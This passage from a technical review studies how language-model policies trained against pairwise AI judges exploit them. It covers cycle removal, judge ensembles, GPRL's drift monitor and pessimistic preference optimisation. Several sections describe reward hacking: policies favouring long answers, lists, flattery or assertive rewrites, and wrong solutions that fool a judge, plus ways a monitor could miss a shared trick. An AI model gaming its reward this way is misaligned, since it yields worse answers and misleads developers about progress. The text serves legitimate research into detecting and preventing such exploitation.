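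When the judge gives only win-or-lose verdicts, even the choice of ranking is arbitrary. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) notes that when all margins are equal, the Kemeny rankings are those that contradict the fewest majorities. Here the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each contradict one majority, so all three are Kemeny rankings. TCR picks one by its tie-breaking rule and gives the three responses advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, whereas win rates would give all three zero. If the responses arrive in random order, these arbitrary choices cancel on average, so they only add noise to training.

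Repairing each group separately doesn't stop the policy from circling either. In the earlier group of two As, one B and one C, TCR puts C first and drops the verdict for B over C. After normalisation, the advantages are the same as with win rates, so the policy still moves toward C. In a group of two Cs, one A and one B, TCR puts B first. Each group has a consistent ranking, but the ranking changes as the policy changes.

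Weighting each contradicted preference by its margin above one half only delays the change. In a group of three As, one B and one C, ranking C last contradicts the preference for C over A three times, for a total of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Ranking C first contradicts only the preference for B over C, which has a weight of 0.2, so C comes first.

### Cleaning the data that train a judge

Developers can also remove cycles earlier, from the data used to train the judge. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the large model Qwen2.5-Max compare 14 language models' answers to the AlpacaEval questions. It judged every pair in both orders, and they counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie, with arrows in both directions.

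ELSPR finds the cyclic groups in each question's graph, where a chain of arrows leads from every response to every other. Within each group, it replaces the original arrows with a ranking by number of wins, and responses with equal wins tie. It then keeps only the verdicts that agree with the repaired graph, about 80% of them. In a simple cycle of A, B and C, each response has the same number of wins, so ELSPR declares a three-way tie and discards all the verdicts instead of picking an arbitrary winner.

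Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on either the full data or the cleaned data, then tested it on answers from seven other models:

| Measure | Full data | Cleaned data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses in a cyclic part | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| Agreement with people | 66.5% | 67.1% |

These rates are much higher than those for cyclic triples because the measure counts every response in a cyclic part, and ties can create cyclic parts. For example, if A beats B but both tie with C, all three responses count. Removing a random 20% of the data didn't improve consistency overall, so the gain didn't come from training on less data.

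The judge trained on cleaned data was much more consistent but hardly more accurate. Cleaning also removes at least one of the two verdicts wherever the larger model's choice depended on the order of the responses, so some of the extra consistency may come from less position bias. If the larger model had stable cyclic preferences, cleaning would train the new judge not to show them.

### Merging several judges

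*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several small judges before removing cycles. Its method, Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising (PGED), adds up the judges' arrows to give each one a weight. It then drops arrows that point up the order, using a weighted version of the same greedy procedure, and ranks each response by how many others it beats directly or through a chain of wins.

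In the main test, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters chose the best of ten answers by Qwen2-72B. The table gives the average score over five benchmarks.

| Method of choosing | Cycles left in | Cycles removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One large judge, Qwen2-72B | 53.07 | 55.02 |
| Three small judges, merged | 54.87 | 56.98 |

Removing cycles added about two points in both cases, but Hu and colleagues give no error bars. An earlier version of the paper, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), reported 56.05 for the full method and the same 54.87 without cycle removal, so the gain nearly doubled between versions.

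The task also suits the method because four of the five benchmarks, including sets of coding and mathematics problems, have answers that can be checked. Any cycle that contains both right and wrong answers must include at least one verdict in which the judge mistakenly chose a wrong answer over a right one.

Hu and colleagues prove that PGED recovers the true ranking with high probability if each judge gets each pair right more than half the time and all errors are independent. With n pairs, none of them tied, and N judges that are each right with probability 0.5 + ε, the chance of failure is at most 2n · exp(−Nε²/2). For ten answers (45 pairs) and judges that are right 80% of the time, this bound falls below 5% only with about 167 judges, and with three judges it guarantees nothing. Language models also tend to share biases, such as a preference for long answers, which merging their verdicts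 doesn't remove.

PGED can also select training data. Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on the responses PGED chose, beat the original model 53.5% of the time on AlpacaEval. Choosing the longest response gave 50.0%, and choosing at random gave 47.1%. On three other sets of prompts, PGED led the longest-response rule by only 1.6 to 1.9 points. These comparisons don't include a version of PGED without cycle removal, so they don't show how much of the gain came from that step.

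### When to remove a cycle

Removing cycles works best when one weak verdict conflicts with many strong ones. In the earlier example, the judge slightly prefers the worst of eight responses to the best but is usually right about every other pair. The equilibrium policy gives the worst response almost half the time, whereas the Kemeny ranking puts it last. The judge's strong preferences support this correction, since each of the other six responses usually loses to the best and beats the worst.

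Removing cycles works badly when a cycle comes from real disagreement. For Condorcet's three voters, the three tied Kemeny rankings are the voters' own rankings, so removing one arrow means arbitrarily choosing one voter and ignoring the other two. If the cycle comes from several criteria, removing an arrow discards a comparison that the judge made correctly under its own rule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TCR may remove valid preferences in such cases, and suggest weighting arrows by the judge's confidence or looking for cyclic patterns that recur across prompts.

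The graph alone doesn't show which preferences are real and which are errors. Repeating each comparison can help. With a threshold of two standard errors, it takes about 11 verdicts to show that a preference of 80% is more than noise, and about 100 for a preference of 60%. At 100 verdicts per pair, a group of eight needs 2,800 calls to the judge, which is too many for every training step. Developers could instead repeat the comparisons on a sample of prompts before training, and use cycle removal only if most of the cycles disappear.

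## Whether pairwise judging resists or invites exploitation

A policy exploits its judge when training makes it win more comparisons without making its responses better. The policy can settle on a response that the judge wrongly prefers to everything else, or it can follow a cycle in which each new version beats the last. Removing cycles doesn't correct a judge that is consistently wrong, such as one that always prefers the longer answer.

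### A dominant exploit

Suppose the judge wrongly prefers some response h to every other response, which makes h a Condorcet winner. If a policy π gives h with a probability below 1, then

P(h ≻ π) = π(h)/2 + Σ π(y) · P(h ≻ y) > 1/2, summed over the other responses y.

So π loses to the policy that always gives h, and that policy is the only equilibrium.

The judge's error can be small, since a 51% preference for h is enough. The error can also favour a whole type of response. If every confidently worded response beats every hesitant one, the Smith set and the equilibrium contain only confident responses. Pásztor and colleagues describe the optimal policy as the one that gives the Condorcet winner when every prompt has one, but that policy is optimal only by the judge's preferences.

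A reward model can do better than the equilibrium policy when one response narrowly beats all the others. Suppose h beats each of seven other responses 51% of the time, while the best of the seven beats the remaining six 90% of the time. The best of the seven then has an average win rate of 84%, compared with 51% for h, so a reward model ranks it first, while the equilibrium policy always gives h.

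### Progress without improvement

Suppose people would find A, B and C in the running example equally good. If a policy follows the judge's preferences from A to C, then to B and back to A, it beats its previous version 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, but ends up where it started.

A developer who compares each version only with the previous one would see three clear wins per lap. These wins add up to about 460 Elo points, which implies that the final version should beat the first 93% of the time, but the two tie because they are the same policy.

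The training reward doesn't reveal the problem either, because in self-play a policy's average win rate against itself is always 50%, whether it is improving, cycling or exploiting the judge.

Training against an intransitive judge can produce both exploitation and cycling in the same run. If a judge prefers flattery to padding, padding to jargon, and jargon to flattery, but prefers all three to a plain answer, the policy first stops giving plain answers and then cycles among the other three.

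### Why comparison might resist exploitation

A policy may be able to keep raising its reward model score with more and more extreme responses, because the score has no upper limit, whereas a win rate can't exceed 1. Suppose a trick beats every ordinary response 90% of the time, ordinary responses tie with each other, and the starting model uses the trick once in a million responses. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy for win rate uses the trick about once in 18,000 responses. A policy trained on Bradley–Terry scores with the same τ uses it 99.97% of the time, because the trick leads by 2.2 points in score but only 0.4 in win rate.

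But the smaller range limits real improvements just as much, and a stronger penalty would have the same effect on a reward model in this example. When τ is 0.01, the equilibrium policy too uses the trick almost every time.

Self-play also keeps changing the opponent, so a trick that only works against weak answers stops helping once the policy gives better ones. But self-play doesn't remove the advantage of a trick that works against every answer. In the example, responses with the trick win 40 percentage points more often than those without it, however common the trick becomes, because its spread lowers both win rates equally.

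The equilibrium may mix responses, which can limit the damage from an exploit that belongs to a cycle. If A is the exploit in the running example, a policy trained on a reward model without a penalty always gives it, while the equilibrium policy gives it a third of the time. If C is the exploit, the reward-model policy never gives it, but the equilibrium policy gives it half the time. Mixing helps only if the judge's other preferences happen to keep the exploit's share low.

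Some evidence that pairwise judging resists exploitation comes from video generation. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) trained a driving-scene generator with either pointwise scores or win rates among the candidates. Pointwise scores sometimes led to reward-hacking artefacts, while win rates consistently produced vehicles with better geometry, texture and lighting. The comparison relies on example images. The pairwise model was also more accurate on test data, so the gain may come from having a better judge.

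### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

Umer and colleagues try to make the reward itself resistant to exploitation. Their method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), treats each plane of the General Preference Model (GPM) as a separate dimension of quality, such as helpfulness or factual accuracy.

For response i and dimension l, GPRL first averages the response's scores against the rest of its group. It then normalises these averages within each dimension, as GRPO does with rewards, to get an advantage A_{i,l}. The response's overall advantage is

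A_i = Σ λ_l · A_{i,l}, summed over the dimensions,

where λ_l is the weight of dimension l. The main experiments used three dimensions with equal weights and groups of eight responses.

Normalising each dimension separately prevents the one with the largest spread from dominating the sum, and limits what any response in a group of eight can gain from a single dimension to about 2.65.

Umer and colleagues prove that GPRL rejects a response that does better than a balanced one on one dimension and worse on all the others if its weighted losses exceed its weighted gain. For example, suppose a balanced response has an advantage of 0.2 on each of three equally weighted dimensions, and a wordy one has 1.5 on verbosity and −0.6 on each of the other two. The totals are 0.6 and 0.3, so the balanced response does better. If the wordy response instead has −0.4 on each of the other two, its total is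 0.7 and training favours it.

The condition is sufficient for rejecting the exploit, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. The proof's comparison with scalar rewards also assumes a scalar reward that already ranks the exploit higher. A scalar reward that summed the same dimensions could reject the exploit too.

Treating every dimension equally can also fail. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study training that combines a reward for correct answers with an easier one, such as a reward for brevity. In their mathematical model, GRPO drifts toward whatever earns the easier reward, even if it normalises each reward separately. A 4-billion-parameter model they trained on the sum of the two rewards solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when brevity counted only for correct answers. GPM's dimensions come from one preference model rather than separate rewards,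 but GPRL combines them in much the same way.

GPRL also monitors drift. It measures each dimension's share of the variance in the group's scores, then computes the KL divergence between the current shares and those at the start of training. If three dimensions start with equal shares, the divergence passes the 0.2 threshold when one share reaches about 65%. A controller then reduces that dimension's weight from 1 to 0.62, raises the other two to 1.19, and makes the KL penalty 50% stronger. It repeats the correction while the drift stays above the threshold and gradually relaxes it afterwards.

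The monitor could miss a trick that every response uses, because it only measures differences between responses. The trick's dimension might even account for a smaller share of the variance than it did originally. If that shift triggered the controller, the controller's formula would raise the dimension's weight.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for policies that started from Llama 3 8B, with preference models of 8 billion parameters.

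| Method | Preference model | Win rate | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | Bradley–Terry | 41.9% | 1,893 |
| GPRL, one dimension | GPM | 44.2% | 1,738 |
| GPRL, dimensions normalised together | GPM | 52.3% | 2,104 |
| GPRL, no controller | GPM | 52.8% | 1,742 |
| GPRL, full | GPM | 56.5% | 1,600 |
| SPPO | Bradley–Terry | 42.6% | 1,948 |
| SPPO | GPM | 39.5% | 2,385 |

GPRL scored 14.6 points higher than GRPO, with shorter answers. It also scored higher on MT-Bench (8.33 to 7.69) and on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user requests (38.0 to 35.4).

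The SPPO results show that a preference model's ability to represent cycles doesn't prevent exploitation by itself. Replacing the Bradley–Terry model with GPM lowered SPPO's win rate by 3.1 points and made its answers 22% longer. Representing cycles probably doesn't explain GPRL's lead either. A single dimension can represent a balanced cycle, but the one-dimensional version scored only 44.2%. Adding a second dimension raised the score to 51.9%, and adding a third raised it to 56.5%.

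The controller's contribution is less clear. GPRL with the controller reached 56.5% by the third pass through the data and stayed there through the fifth, while the version without it fell from 55.9% after the second pass to 47.8% after the fifth. But the gap was already 3.7 points after the third pass, when drift without the controller was only 0.11. The controller acts only when drift passes 0.2, so unless drift had briefly done so earlier, the gap must have another cause, such as chance differences between runs.

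GPRL's lead on AlpacaEval is more convincing because its answers are short and the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, tends to favour longer ones. But no humans judged the trained models on these benchmarks, and Umer and colleagues acknowledge that GPRL amplifies any biases in its preference model.

### Distractors, length and order

The strongest evidence that comparison makes judges easier to sway comes from distractor tests by Tripathi and colleagues. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, complex or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its errors. They counted a flip when the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

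| Judge | Flips, pairwise | Flips, absolute scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

The larger judges were no more reliable overall than the small ones.

A second experiment by Tripathi and colleagues suggests why. They wrote pairs of responses that followed the same three formatting instructions, which a program could check. They told the judges to consider only the formatting and allowed them to declare a tie. The judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons, whereas 85% to 93% of the absolute scores were tied. A judge that rarely declares a tie between equally compliant responses has to pick a winner using some other difference, and style is often the only one left.

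Pairwise judges became much worse at choosing the response that followed all the instructions when the other response broke one or two but sounded assertive, while absolute scores stayed about as accurate as before. Making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive moved those models well up a leaderboard based on pairwise comparisons, but had a smaller effect under absolute scoring.

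Absolute scores may flip less often partly because they are less sensitive to any change. A judge that gave every answer the same score would never flip. Researchers could check this by improving the content of the losing answer and measuring how often the judgment changes under each format. A neutral paraphrase would also show how many flips come from rewording alone.

Tripathi and colleagues didn't train a policy against these judges, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment that trained one against a pairwise judge. The researchers showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it chose, because they thought that seeing a correct solution might stop it from believing an incorrect one. The policy exploited this judge faster than it exploited a judge that saw one solution at a time, when the number of judgments was matched. The judge's choices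 depended on factors other than correctness, and the pairwise reward trained the policy to exploit those factors more efficiently.

This result fits the evidence that pairwise rewards often train policies better than pointwise scores on open-ended tasks. A more informative reward helps a policy learn both the judge's standards and the judge's mistakes.

Position bias is harder for a policy to exploit than some other biases. *Think Before You Score* found that reversing the order of a pair often changed the verdict, especially with smaller judges, and warns that this could give contradictory rewards for the same pair. But a policy can't control where its response appears, so if the order is random, position bias mostly adds noise that the policy can't exploit.

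A policy controls the length of its answers, and it can exploit length under pointwise marks too. In the PROSPER experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training on RLCF's pointwise marks lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval but raised its raw win rate from 37.1% to 41.4%. More generally, content unrelated to quality can sway a judge in either format.

### Preference hacking and pessimism

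*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) studies how policies exploit learned preference models. A preference model learns from a limited set of comparisons and can be badly wrong about responses unlike those it has seen. Training may then push the policy toward such responses. The paper calls this preference hacking.

One remedy is pessimism, where developers train the policy against the least favourable of all the preference functions that explain the data about equally well, rather than a single fitted one. This works naturally with reward models, because unfamiliar responses get low scores and the policy avoids them.

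With pairwise preferences, pessimism can have the opposite effect. Suppose the data show that y₁ always beats y₂ but include no comparisons with y₃. Pessimism assumes that the opponent's response wins any untested comparison. If the policy gives y₁ with probability a and y₃ with probability c, its worst-case win rate is therefore a/2 against y₁ and c/2 against y₃. The best choice is a = c = 1/2, so the policy gives the untested response half the time. If y₁ in fact always beats y₃, a policy that always gives y₁ would beat this one 75% of the time.

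Gupta and colleagues therefore restrict the opponent to policies whose responses the data cover well. They prove that, under the true preferences, the resulting policy has a win rate of at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε)

against any such policy. Here ε bounds how much the plausible preference functions disagree on average over the data, and C limits how far the covered policies may depart from the data. Setting C to 4 covers every policy that makes no response more than twice as likely as it is in the data. In that case, an ε of 0.01 guarantees a win rate of only 10%, and a guarantee of 45% requires an ε of about 0.00016. The bound shows that the restriction solves the problem in principle, but says little about performance with realistic amounts of data.

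Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O) is a practical method that trains the policy and the preference model against each other. It updates the policy to beat a moving average of its past versions, and updates the preference model to lower the policy's win rate. A penalty keeps the preference model close to its original predictions on familiar responses, so the policy can keep a high win rate only where the data support it. A variant called PRPO does the same with a Bradley–Terry reward model.

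Gupta and colleagues tested both on summaries of Reddit posts and conversations with a helpful assistant. They compared them with DPO, REINFORCE trained on a reward model, and Munos and colleagues' Nash-EMA, which trains on a pairwise preference model without pessimism. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the best version from each method.

| Opponent | P3O's win rate, summaries | P3O's win rate, helpfulness |
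| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 65% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 63% | 54% |
| Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% |
| PRPO | 53% | 59% |

On the helpfulness task, the policies trained with REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote responses 40% to 50% longer than those trained with P3O and PRPO. Nearly all of the REINFORCE policy's responses were lists, as were more than half of the Nash-EMA policy's. Using a pairwise preference model therefore didn't stop these policies from exploiting length.

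Nash-EMA probably beat P3O because Gemini, like the training model, prefers long answers. When the researchers asked for answers that were concise as well as helpful, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA.

The experiments also show why a KL penalty is an imperfect defence. REINFORCE's summaries became too long even though its policy stayed closer to the starting model than those of P3O and PRPO. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found a good policy far from the starting model by training on pessimistic scores without a KL penalty. Pessimism can therefore also help without pairwise preferences. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to choosing the best of several responses, although its proofs cover only a simplified setting.

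Pessimism protects against errors caused by missing data, but not against a consistent bias in the data. If annotators consistently preferred long answers, every preference function that fits their choices would also favor them.

### Telling progress from circling

Playing each saved version of the policy against all earlier ones can reveal circling. The table shows how often each version would beat the earlier ones in the running example, where the versions give A, C, B and A in turn.

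| | against version 1 (A) | against version 2 (C) | against version 3 (B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 2 (C) | 60% | | |
| Version 3 (B) | 20% | 70% | |
| Version 4 (A) | 50% | 40% | 80% |

Each saved version of the policy beats the one before it, but version 3 loses badly to version 1, and version 4 loses to version 2. If the policy were improving, it should keep beating its older versions. Comparing every pair of ten saved versions takes 45 matchups on each prompt.

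This test can't detect a dominant exploit. A policy that uses the same trick more and more often will beat all its earlier versions, just as an improving policy would. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that developers therefore need evidence of quality that is independent of the score they are optimising.

| | Training judge, against earlier versions | Independent evidence of quality |
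| --- | --- | --- |
| Real improvement | beats them all | improves |
| Dominant exploit | beats them all | stays flat or gets worse |
| Circling | beats the last version but loses to some older ones | shows no lasting gain |

A second judge is the easiest source of independent evidence, but it only catches errors that it doesn't share with the first. For example, a second judge that shares Gemini's preference for long answers won't catch the errors this preference causes. Changing the second judge's instructions, such as by instructing it to favor concise answers, can expose some shared biases.

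Answer keys and automatic tests are better where they exist. The debate experiment, for example, could compare the judge's verdicts with actual accuracy. For open-ended writing, developers need people to compare old and new versions without knowing which is which. With about 400 comparisons, a 55% win rate is two standard errors above 50%.

### Cycles or ordinary bias

No published experiment appears to have isolated cycles in a judge's preferences, rather than ordinary bias, as the cause of exploitation. The policies described above learned to write long answers, overuse lists or submit wrong solutions that the judge liked, and a judge with a consistent ranking could reward all of these. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the judge's preferences among the five methods formed a complete ranking on each task, even though some methods were clearly exploiting length.

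Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive preferences in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B. But they measured this separately from the distractor experiments, so the results don't show whether distractors work better where preferences are cyclic. Huang and colleagues constructed cycles to test what preference models could learn, but didn't test how a policy might exploit them.

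The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model suggests a way to separate the effects of cycles from those of biased scores. Using tasks with checkable answers, researchers could train one policy against a judge that uses only the model's scores and another against a judge that adds a strong cyclic part to the same scores. Both judges would share any bias in the scores, such as a preference for length, so if the second policy circled or became less accurate than the first, the cyclic part would be responsible. A third policy, trained with random noise of the same size in place of the cyclic part, would show whether the harm came from the cycles or from a less reliable judge.
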